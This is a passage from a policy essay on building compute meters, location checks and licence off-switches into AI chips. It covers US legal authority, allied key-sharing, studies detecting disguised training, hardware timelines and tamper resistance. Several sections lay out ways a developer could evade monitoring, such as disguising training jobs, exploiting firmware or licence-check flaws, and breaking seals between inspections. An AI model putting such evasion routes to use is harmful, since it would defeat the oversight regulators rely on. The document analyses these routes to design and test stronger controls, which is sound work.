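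Congress could limit the danger by requiring the regulator to publish its conditions and sign every licence that met them. It could require a judge's approval before the regulator refused a renewal, and make licences last long enough for a hearing. It could also give a court a share of the signing key.

But a two-week wait that protected a lawful company would also let an unlawful training run finish, since the largest clusters could reach 10^26 FLOP within days. Congress could allow an immediate halt in emergencies, with a hearing within days, but a government determined to abuse the switch would then declare an emergency. No waiting period solves both problems, and this seems to me the hardest objection for supporters to answer.

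### Small chipmakers and foreign customers

A mandate would cost Nvidia less per chip than it would cost a newcomer. If a secure meter took $100 million to develop, a company selling five million chips would spend $20 on each, and one selling 50,000 would spend $2,000. A government could pay for a shared design that any chipmaker could use. Exempting small chipmakers would be simpler, but it would create a domestic supply of chips without the controls.

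Functions that only report may be fairly cheap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that location signals were the least expensive way to track chips, according to Infobae. Chip owners may want such functions anyway. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But customers have no comparable reason to want a switch that someone else controls.

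Nvidia also argues that such switches would destroy foreign trust in American technology. Its sales to Chinese data centres are near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so it has little left to lose there, and buyers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia matter more. Security specialists cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* think chipmakers can add location checks without weakening a chip or exposing customers' data. That should reassure buyers worried about tracking, but no engineering can guarantee that Washington will never use an off-switch. Activating the switch only in American data centres would help a little, though foreign customers would still be buying hardware that contained it.

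### What American law would allow

No federal statute clearly lets a regulator require these functions in chips sold and used in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide powers over exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but a sale to a data centre in Texas is none of these.

The department's authority over how chips are used is questionable even abroad. Its November rule tries to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries, and Nvidia supports legislation to give such rules explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If rules about Chinese companies abroad need explicit authority, a rule about how American companies use chips at home would need it more.

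The Defense Production Act provides some of the authority needed to mandate controls. President Biden used it to demand information, and a later president might use it to demand compute totals. But the Act's power to give defence orders priority is poorly suited to redesigning every AI chip. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of major economic importance. Emergency economic powers are no better suited, because they cover transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

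Congress could pass a new law under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Precedents include the wiretap law that Ball criticises and a 2012 law that led regulators to require electronic devices in lorries to record drivers' hours. Companies would probably still challenge a chip mandate on three constitutional grounds.

Developers could argue that a training licence restricts speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and developers might say it also protects training a model. The government would answer that a limit on the number of operations applies regardless of the model's output, and courts usually treat content-neutral limits more leniently. That answer would be weaker for a rule that singled out certain subjects, as the Biden order did with its lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

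A compulsory meter could also count as a search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. The Court allows more intrusive inspection in a few closely regulated industries, but AI development isn't established as one of them. Lorry drivers challenged their recording devices on similar grounds and lost in an appeals court in 2016, but their industry had a long history of regulation. A meter would be easier to defend if it sent only totals and developers could contest any demand for more.

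The remaining claim is that the government has taken private property without paying for it. This would be hard to win for new chips, because buyers would know about the function when they bought them. Owners would have a better case if a compulsory update restricted chips they already owned, or if their chips stood idle for months. A company whose chips were shut down without a prompt hearing could separately claim that the government had denied it due process.

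Bernabei and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether the government can make a company help it break into the company's own products. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple refused. The FBI paid someone else to break in before the courts could settle the dispute. The case involved a general statute from 1789, so a specific law on chips would give the government a stronger position than it had against Apple.

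### Whose keys would allied developers depend on?

A French company such as Mistral would have little influence over an American regulator that controlled its chips. French officials were suspicious even of reporting rules. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said the Biden order helped in "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing foreign developers.

Nvidia's new tracking requirement already creates a mild form of this dependence, because European neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence while their American competitors are exempt. Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which also reports that the tool sends its readings to a cloud service Nvidia runs. American law can require many technology companies to hand over data they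 control, even when they store it abroad, so moving the servers to Europe might not keep the readings from the US government.

Allies could solve most of the problem as far as reporting goes. Checking a chip's signature requires only the chipmaker's public key, so a French or European regulator could collect and verify readings itself. It would still have to trust the chipmaker to have built a meter that reports accurately.

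Control over a switch is harder to share. Suppose the United States, Britain and France each hold a key, and a chip in France needs a valid licence to run.

| Who signs | Who can stop the French chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The United States | France depends on American goodwill |
| France alone | France | A lenient French regulator could attract developers avoiding American rules |
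| All three together | Any one of the three | Each ally has a veto over the others' industries |
| Any two of the three | Any two that refuse | No country can stop a dangerous run by itself |

If *m* of *n* countries must sign a licence, then *n* − *m* + 1 refusals will block it. Allies can make an abusive shutdown harder only by making a justified one harder too. Requiring two of three signatures seems the most acceptable option for a middle-sized country, since the United States couldn't act against Mistral without persuading Britain or France. The other two could still outvote France, and a joint refusal would matter in an emergency only if the licences were short.

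For France, national control would probably mean control by the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But even a European licence key would give Europe only partial control of an Nvidia chip. If the licence check runs in firmware, Nvidia can replace it by signing an update, and an American court or agency might order Nvidia to do so. Europe would need chips that accepted new firmware only if Europe had signed it too, or that had the European public key wired permanently into their circuits. Chipmakers would have to design either feature into the hardware before selling it.

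## Whether a breach would show in what a chip can measure

A chip can help enforce a rule only if breaking the rule changes something the chip can measure. A chip can count its operations, record the data passing through it and identify its firmware. With protected hardware, it could also take a fingerprint of the model it is running. Supporters and opponents of a mandate disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Counting operations looks valuable for enforcing a cap on training compute but nearly useless for enforcing a limit on risk.

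| Rule | What a regulator has to find out | What chips could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or licence on training compute | How many operations went into one model | Signed counts, if something ties them to that model |
| Minimum share of compute for outside customers | How much work the company did for outsiders | Total operations, and an estimate of how many were training |
| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Which model researchers used, when and for what | The model's fingerprint and the time |
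| Limit on assessed risk | How likely the company's work is to cause a catastrophe | Proof that the company ran a particular test |

### Counting a training run

A cap on training compute is the rule best suited to metering, because it limits the number of operations, which a chip can count. For a small company, the total count can be enough to show compliance. If all its chips together performed fewer than 10^26 operations in a year, no training run it carried out that year can have exceeded 10^26.

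The regulator would learn much less from a frontier developer's total, because the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would perform 10^26 operations every 29 days even if it only answered customers' questions. The regulator would need something like FlexHEG's receipts to tell which operations had trained a model.

Signed totals could still help check a developer's accounts. Suppose the training runs it reported and the work it billed to customers came to 3 × 10^26 operations, but its chips had performed 5 × 10^26. The company would have to explain the difference. Internal research might account for all of it, so the regulator would also need a way to tell training from other work.

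### Telling training from inference

Training and inference both run text forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) systematically tested whether disguised training can be detected, which earlier work had not done. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of GPU. Over about 1,400 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then devised 20 families of disguise and tested the software on each family after training it only on the others. Its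 accuracy averaged 92 percent and was lowest against disguises whose designers had studied its inner workings, of which it recognised 43 to 87 percent.

The largest machines in these tests had eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier run uses, although the software did better on multi-GPU training than on single-GPU training. The readings are also worthless if the operator can falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari want tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and a secure start-up for the monitoring software. These tests are good evidence for a modest chip-level mechanism, because the readings already exist and only need protection.

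An inspector might not need the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of recording, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They used 17 open-weight models, the largest with 21 billion weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect a disguise they hadn't anticipated. The disguises reduced training speed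 by 28 to 69 percent.

A meter on a whole building's power supply might also detect training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rhythm produced when thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, which would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. With a full day's data and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise they found.

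In small experiments, training with that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If the penalty were the same at frontier scale, the 29-day run would take about 56 to 106 days. However, the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre in which one job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI workload's peak power. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

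Neither method requires any change to the chip. A regulator with a legal right to enter an American data centre could install its own meters, so the value of protected chip readings depends on how much information they would add to the meter readings.

### Reserving compute for outside customers

Enforcing a rule that reserves 70 percent of compute for outside customers requires measuring how a company divides its compute. Chip readings could prove some breaches. If 40 percent of the compute went to training, at most 60 percent was left for customers, so the company broke the rule. But if only 20 percent went to training, the company might still have broken it, because the remaining 80 percent includes its own use of its models.

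It is hard to distinguish a company's work for customers from its own work because the calculations can be identical. A model performs the same kind of forward pass whether it is answering a customer's question or writing training data for its successor. A chip can record how much data it sends out, but that data usually goes to another of the company's machines first, so the record wouldn't show whether it reached a customer. Auditors would still have to check customer bills.

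Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of it consists of inference. Suppose a model generates 16 equally long answers to each question, and the developer trains it on the best four. Generating takes two operations per weight for each token and training takes six, so generation accounts for 32 of every 56 operations, or 57 percent. A classifier that detected only backward passes would miss more than half of the computation used to improve the model. Generation would take an even larger share of chip time, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

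Disguising training could make the measured share too low. If a company trained on 40 percent of its chips and the software recognised 60 percent of that training, it would appear to be training on 24 percent. False alarms at the rate Rahman and Tajdari found would raise that to about 26 percent, and the company would still seem to comply. In their tests, only training on a single GPU went undetected that often, so this example is pessimistic about detecting a frontier developer's training.

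### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants the law to make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a better one, but Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. As a reason for concern, the article cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

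A meter can't enforce Anthropic's own rule, because the rule depends on the purpose of the work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that when a model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. An engineer who asks it to speed up a piece of software may want to run safety tests faster or train the next model faster. The chip performs the same operations either way, and the resulting software may serve both purposes.

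A large breach might also use too little computation to notice in the totals. Suppose 1,000 researchers each exchange 10 million tokens a day with a model that applies a trillion weights to each token. At two operations per weight, this takes 2 × 10^22 operations a day, or about 0.6 percent of what the 100,000-chip cluster performs. Those conversations could matter a great deal to the company's research and still look like an ordinary fluctuation in demand.

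Protected hardware could help more by identifying the model. If the developer registered the new model's fingerprint, chips could record when they loaded the model, and a key service could keep it off the main research cluster until the waiting period ended. Safety staff could use it on separate machines in the meantime. But further training would change the fingerprint, and a smaller model trained on the new model's answers would have a different one. Someone would also have to decide whether a model advanced the frontier enough for the rule to apply.

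The hardware could therefore restrict where people used the model, but an evaluator would still have to judge their purpose. A longer wait, such as the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest, would give evaluators more time to find a breach, but it wouldn't make the researchers' purpose easier to measure.

### A limit on assessed risk

A chip cannot directly measure whether a company has exceeded a limit on risk, because that is a judgement. If the law allowed a 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe and assessors concluded that a company's work carried a 2 percent chance, the finding of a breach would rest on their estimate. Two models trained with the same compute could carry very different risks because of their training data, their safeguards or the people allowed to use them.

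Hardware could make some of the evidence more reliable. Ansari says protected hardware might one day prove that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it left a prohibited dataset out of training. A matching fingerprint could also show that the company released the same model the assessors tested, which would prevent it from submitting a cautious model for testing and releasing another.

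Even with a signed test result, assessors would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough and what the results meant. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the ideal rule, but concede that its subjectivity makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

According to Parekh, Amodei also wants to pace the frontier, which would mean blocking models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities. An independent laboratory could measure some capabilities with private tests. But a test score would trigger the block, and a score can rise without any increase in training compute.

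### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

A compute cap is the rule best suited to metering, but it works only if the compute used to train a model bears some relation to how dangerous the model is. That relation weakens as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The smaller run would need about 3,500 H100s for three months instead of 30,000, and many more companies could afford it.

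Estimates of this improvement vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). After two years, the capability in the example would therefore need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Europe's threshold of 10^25 lies within that range, so the law might not cover the later model. Their data ended in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would bring the figure to about 6 × 10^24.

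Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues want the European threshold raised to 10^26 and reviewed regularly. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on the companies at the frontier, but as training becomes more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to cover every model with a given capability. Even chips that measured compute perfectly would not resolve this conflict, because compute would be no better a guide to danger.

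Some of the compute that improves a model's performance no longer goes into its initial training. A developer can let a finished model run longer on each question, which uses more inference compute and leaves the weights unchanged. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use this extra compute to serve outsiders or to train better models internally. If they use it to serve outsiders, stolen weights become somewhat less valuable, presumably because a thief also needs the chips to run them well. If they use it internally, a law that counts only the final training steps will understate the effort behind the next model.

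Ansari lists four loopholes in compute thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, and a meter could help with about half of them. A company can improve an existing model with a small amount of further training, or enlarge one it first trained below the threshold. A running total of compute attached to the weights would reveal both, provided the earlier training also ran on governed chips. The FRONTIER Act's count would still leave out training by another company that had downloaded the weights.

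The other two loopholes are to train a new model with help from an older one, as in distillation, and to use more compute when the model answers questions. Compute receipts would not show that a new model's training data included an older model's answers. Lambert's upper estimate of the copying from Claude is 400 billion tokens. Training a model on that many tokens, using a trillion weights for each token, would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 3 percent of the American threshold, though the developer would also need a capable model to start from.

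### Training across distant sites

A developer could also split one training run across several sites, so that no single building's meter recorded all of it. How much this matters depends on the connections between the sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in several data centres linked by its own fast network. Such sites are each large, and a regulator could add up their compute if it knew they were part of the same run.

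Training over ordinary internet connections would be harder to find, but such runs are still much smaller. The largest with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers around the world trained for a project called Templar. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about one two-hundredth of the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much.

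INTELLECT-1, which finished in late 2024, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the record for these projects rose eightfold in a little over a year. If that pace continued, such a run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 2029, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. A frontier developer has little reason to train this way, since its own data centres are faster.

### What the largest runs still reveal

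Supporters of compute rules can accept most of these problems and still defend a threshold for frontier developers. The first company to reach a new capability will usually have one of the largest clusters, and efficiency gains help that company too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured efficiency improvement appears only at large scale, which suggests that small developers have gained less. A rule that covered the five or ten largest companies could give governments early notice of a dangerous capability, even if hundreds of others acquired it two years later.

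That is a good argument for the rule but a weaker one for enforcing it in the chip, because inspectors can also find such large runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible without new technology.

### A test on real workloads

None of the three detection studies covered a real frontier cluster, where pre-training, reinforcement learning, safety research and customer service may run side by side. IFP considers none of the verification technologies mature and cites an estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It proposes a competition in which teams run real AI workloads on small clusters and make mock agreements about how the clusters will be used. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

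This would be a better test than asking researchers to invent disguises for their own detectors. But each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough to run and cool fewer than 1,000 H100s. A larger trial could follow at a frontier developer's data centre, where engineers who know its systems would try to conceal training at times the inspectors don't know. It would have to last months and measure how often the inspectors raised false alarms, how far they misjudged the share of compute used for training, and how much the concealment cost.

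The inspectors should work first with bills, logs and their own power meters, and then add signed readings from the chips. If the chip readings reduced the error in the estimated training share from 10 percentage points to 2, Congress could weigh that benefit against the cost of a mandate. If they made little difference, domestic rules would provide little reason to build protected counters into chips. A waiting period would need a separate trial, in which evaluators read samples of researchers' requests and tried to tell capability research from safety work.

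## Whether the hardware could be installed in time and trusted

No chipmaker yet sells an AI chip with the protected counters that such a trial would test. To be useful, a chip-level mechanism must reach the large clusters before a company uses them for something dangerous, and must withstand that company's attempts to defeat it. These aims conflict. A firmware update could reach installed chips within months but offers the least protection against an owner who wants to get round it. Sealed hardware would protect better but could take most of a decade to spread.

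### How long the work would take

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop adequate on-chip security in 18 months to 4 years. Physical protection is most of the difficulty, because existing chips already have much of the other security needed. For example, iPhones use security features in their chips to block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

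Ansari, citing the CNAS report, allows another four years for the mechanism to become widespread enough. The two stages total 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6-8+".

A forecast from early 2026, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, starts with the same report's more pessimistic estimate that fully tamper-proof hardware would take 4 to 8 years just to develop. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips in major data centres, so it puts wide deployment between about 2032 and 2037. Equipment added to existing servers, combined with occasional inspections, might be in wide use between 2029 and 2033. All these dates would be about a year later if chip companies waited for governments to set policy first. The forecast describes the dates as feasible rather than likely because they assume ample money and willing chipmakers.

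Neither has appeared so far. FlexHEG's designers hoped to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, less than the cost of running 100,000 chips for a day at $2 an hour each, and a team demonstrated an early prototype the same month. By early 2026, no FlexHEG project was active, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* Hardware security costs a lot to develop and brings in little revenue.

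The parts that matter most for trust are unfinished. A later design report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), still listed a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy secure processor as future projects. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

Some smaller efforts continue. The start-up Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that technicians can add to existing servers, and another, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, philanthropic funders offered grants for designs and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, giving priority to firmware updates and retrofits over anything that needs a new chip design.

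Nvidia has made more progress with functions its customers want, including attestation, confidential computing and location tracking. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available, as Representative Foster had claimed. But Foster also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, which Tom's Hardware considered much harder technically. None of Nvidia's features measures how much compute went into a model or stops a chip whose owner lacks a training licence.

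### Against the dates for automated AI research

Many supporters want these controls in place before AI systems can do most AI research themselves, because models might then improve too quickly for officials to follow. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies have commercial reasons to sound confident.

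If Congress passed a mandate in mid-2027 and chipmakers started work that day, they would finish development around the end of 2028 by CNAS's fastest estimate. The new chips would then take several years to come into wide use. They would therefore be too late for OpenAI's target even if everything went well, and a regulator who took that target seriously would have to rely on firmware, inspectors and court orders.

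Other forecasters expect much more time. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the best professionals at every mainly non-physical job, and automated AI research could come long before that. But if research automation arrives in the late 2030s, there would be time to install sealed hardware even under the slow estimates. The case for starting development now doesn't depend on which forecast is right, because the research costs little compared with the chips.

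Europe could also move first. The AI Act already covers the largest models, and an amendment could require companies to run them on governed chips so that officials could check the compute figures. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives about a 25 percent chance that the EU will adopt some requirement of this kind before 2029, including a minimal one that a firmware update could satisfy. The paper states that its probabilities rest largely on intuition.

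### Firmware, retrofits and new silicon

| Route | When it could be in wide use | What it could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Within months | Most recent AI chips already installed | Depends on security features that chipmakers did not design to resist the owner |
| Retrofit | About 2029 to 2033 | Servers in major data centres | The owner has the hardware before the protection arrives |
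| New silicon | About 2032 to 2037 | Only chips made after the redesign | Arrives late and leaves older chips ungoverned |

A firmware update could add location checks, a simple operating licence and signed readings from chips' existing counters. CNAS suggested using early versions on exported chips as an extra precaution. In an American data centre, auditors could find chips that had missed the update by requiring each one to attest to its firmware.

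However, nothing in an existing chip forces its owner to install the update. A chip that never needed a licence will keep running its old firmware, and only the law or the threat of losing the maker's support can make the owner change it. Once updated, the chip must also reject older firmware, or the owner could reinstall it. CNAS proposes to solve this in future chips with a hardened security module that stops the chip from running unless its firmware and licence are up to date.

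Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* is generally sceptical of software-only approaches. Cryptographic proofs that a computation took place as described need no new hardware, but the paper calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. It also points out that people have many cheap ways to undermine security that doesn't extend into the hardware. The exception is protecting weights, which Gomes considers achievable on current chips. Full governance by the chip itself isn't yet available on most hardware.

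Retrofits suit a domestic regulator better than an export official, because a handful of companies own or rent almost all the machines that matter. O'Gara and colleagues think designs that can be added to existing chips are especially valuable, since factories are making growing numbers of ungoverned chips. But AI chips run extremely hot, so an enclosure has to let heat out without creating an opening for tampering. The enclosure would also keep technicians from reaching broken parts.

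False alarms would be a nuisance at this scale. If each of a developer's 100,000 chips had its own enclosure, and each enclosure falsely reported tampering once a century, the cluster would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or 80 during the 29-day training run in the earlier example. Under some proposed designs, an alarm would permanently disable the chip, so the developer would lose 80 working chips a month. A domestic regulator has a practical reason to prefer alarms that only leave a record for an inspector, because the developer would then lose very little.

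### The chips installed before a mandate

When computing capacity grows quickly, new chips soon provide most of it. If total capacity grows 2.5 times a year, every new chip is governed and no old chip retires, chips installed before a mandate make up 1/2.5², or 16 percent, of capacity after two years and about 6 percent after three. These shares are fairly sensitive to the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in total capacity | Ungoverned share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
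|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |

These percentages overstate how well a mandate would enforce a fixed compute threshold, because the old chips would still be available and just as fast. A company with 30,000 ungoverned H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, both in the year of the mandate and three years later. If training efficiency tripled each year, the later run would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in the year of the mandate.

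The largest training runs would also have grown. If they grew as fast as total capacity, they would be almost 16 times larger after three years, and a company using only its old chips would have fallen well behind. A mandate could therefore cover the most advanced models fairly soon, but it would take much longer to prevent companies from reaching a given level of capability unobserved.

The problem of old chips shrinks as they wear out and become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an AI chip's working life is around three years, though owners may keep some longer. Inspectors could also record the serial numbers of a developer's old chips and ask for proof when it sold or scrapped them. These checks would limit the problem at large American companies, but not with a buyer who acquired used chips secretly.

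Delay before the mandate takes effect matters even more. At the same growth rate, the world would have about four times today's capacity after 18 months of development and 39 times after four years, all of it ungoverned. Today's chips would make up less than 3 percent of the four-year total. Most of the ungoverned chips a future regulator would face don't exist yet, so a retrofit designed now would be worth more if it also fit chips made later.

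### Who would tamper with the chips

How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. CNAS distinguishes three situations. In the mildest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In the middle, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In the most hostile, they spend heavily and don't care if they are discovered.

O'Gara and colleagues define several levels of protection. Tamper-evident hardware doesn't prevent an attack, but it lets an inspector quickly see that one has happened. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof hardware defeats every attacker the designers have in mind. A treaty with a hostile state might need hardware that is close to tamper-proof, because the state could keep inspectors out of its data centres. An American regulator might need less protection, because it can send inspectors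 to check the hardware.

A large American developer would also find physical tampering hard to hide. To complete 10^26 FLOP in three months, it would have to alter about 30,000 H100s. If each took a technician two hours, the work would occupy 30 people for a year, and any of them could report it. Executives would risk prison. Ansari concludes that protection against commercial actors only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. Ansari's model is international nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that any cheating leaves evidence.

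But a company would more likely attack the software than the chip. According to Ansari, a commercial developer's realistic options are to exploit weak firmware, exploit flaws in the licence check or disguise its training jobs. Three or four engineers might find a flaw that could be exploited on every chip of the same type without breaking a seal, so tamper-evident packaging would not help. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with these attacks, so for domestic rules the quality of the firmware probably matters more than the strength of the enclosure.

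Relying on tamper evidence also gives up much of what supporters wanted from hardware, which was to prevent breaches that fines couldn't undo. If inspectors visit every three months, a company could break the seals the day after one visit and finish its 29-day training run long before the next. The inspectors would find the evidence and the company would face prosecution, but the model would already exist. Tamper evidence is good enough for compute reports, which only require that false figures be caught and deterred. An emergency off-switch would have to resist tampering by its owner for at least as long as officials needed to respond.

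A company's motives could change as well. O'Gara and colleagues note that getting around the controls might bring a large economic or military advantage. A developer that thought it was weeks away from an unbeatable lead might accept being caught, and would then no longer fit CNAS's mildest category.

### How well confidential computing resists its owner

Model weights need stronger protection against tampering than compute reports do, because evidence of tampering comes after the weights have been stolen. The attacker may also be a foreign intelligence service with an employee inside the data centre. Confidential computing protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but its designers have generally treated sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections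 of leading confidential-computing products and undermine their attestations. Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to withstand such attacks.

The vendors' answer is reasonable for a bank renting a server from a reputable cloud company, but much less reassuring for a regulator, because the company with physical access is the one whose reports the regulator wants to check. Ansari cites a RAND assessment that the H100's security features do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack. The features make the controls harder to bypass but do not fully prevent it. Guards, cameras and restricted access can protect a developer's weights from outsiders, but the developer controls these measures.

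Hardware security has a discouraging history. Ansari calls Intel's older confidential-computing system, SGX, a cautionary example because researchers kept finding new flaws in it. A chipmaker can fix a software flaw with an update, but if researchers break an encryption method built into the circuits, owners may have to replace the chips.

The new designs may also need more room on the chip than proposed. Ansari doubts that Petrie's security blocks could fit protection against known attacks into fewer than 40,000 transistors. If each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5 percent. A chipmaker would notice the extra cost, but it doesn't seem large enough to rule out the design.

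### When the developer designs the chip

Some of the largest developers now design chips or help design them, although the discussion so far has assumed that one company makes the chip and another trains the model. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs it designs. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it was working with Amazon on future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design, with the first due in the second half of 2026. O'Gara and colleagues also name Microsoft and Meta among the companies with chip projects.

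A regulator can treat Nvidia's signature on a compute reading as third-party evidence, although Nvidia wants to keep its customers happy. If Google designs the meter, signs the firmware and installs the private keys, its signed reading is close to another self-report. Google has a strong incentive to make its reported anti-theft tracking accurate, but it could gain a great deal from a flaw in a meter that restricts its own training.

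To build a false meter, Google would need its chip engineers to keep quiet, and perhaps its design partners and the factory too. But a few engineers could leave a subtle weakness in the design, and investigators might never be able to show it was deliberate.

A regulator could reduce the danger by keeping the most sensitive parts out of the developer's control. An independent supplier could provide the meter or secure processor, and the factory could install the keys under the supervision of outside inspectors. The chip could run only firmware that both the developer and the regulator had signed. Petrie and colleagues recommend making the FlexHEG design open source so that outsiders can check it, and two open designs for the security core, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist. Google helped to start both. Anyone can read the designs, so Google's involvement doesn't rule them out, but somebody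 would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the published design.

Each company's chip would need its own version of the mechanism and its own review. Exempting developers' own chips would be much easier, but it would encourage every large developer to design its own.

### What independent testing would involve

Nobody can judge these mechanisms from design documents. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to start with existing parts, such as protected areas of processors, counters and secure memory, because their makers designed them to resist different attackers. The work would be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. They suggest adapting the US government's FIPS 140 standard, which sets security levels for devices that hold encryption keys, to cover hot, fast AI chips and leaks through signals such as power use. CNAS recommends official teams that try to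 break the hardware, payments to outsiders who report flaws, and a public prize for finding weaknesses in AI chips already on sale.

The testers would have to be independent of both the chipmaker and the developer. They would need the design files, and they would have to pick finished chips at random from ordinary deliveries, since a company could otherwise send them specially prepared ones. One team should have the access of a data-centre administrator, who can change software but can't open the machines. Another should have a technician's physical access and a realistic budget. A national laboratory could check whether someone had altered the design during manufacture.

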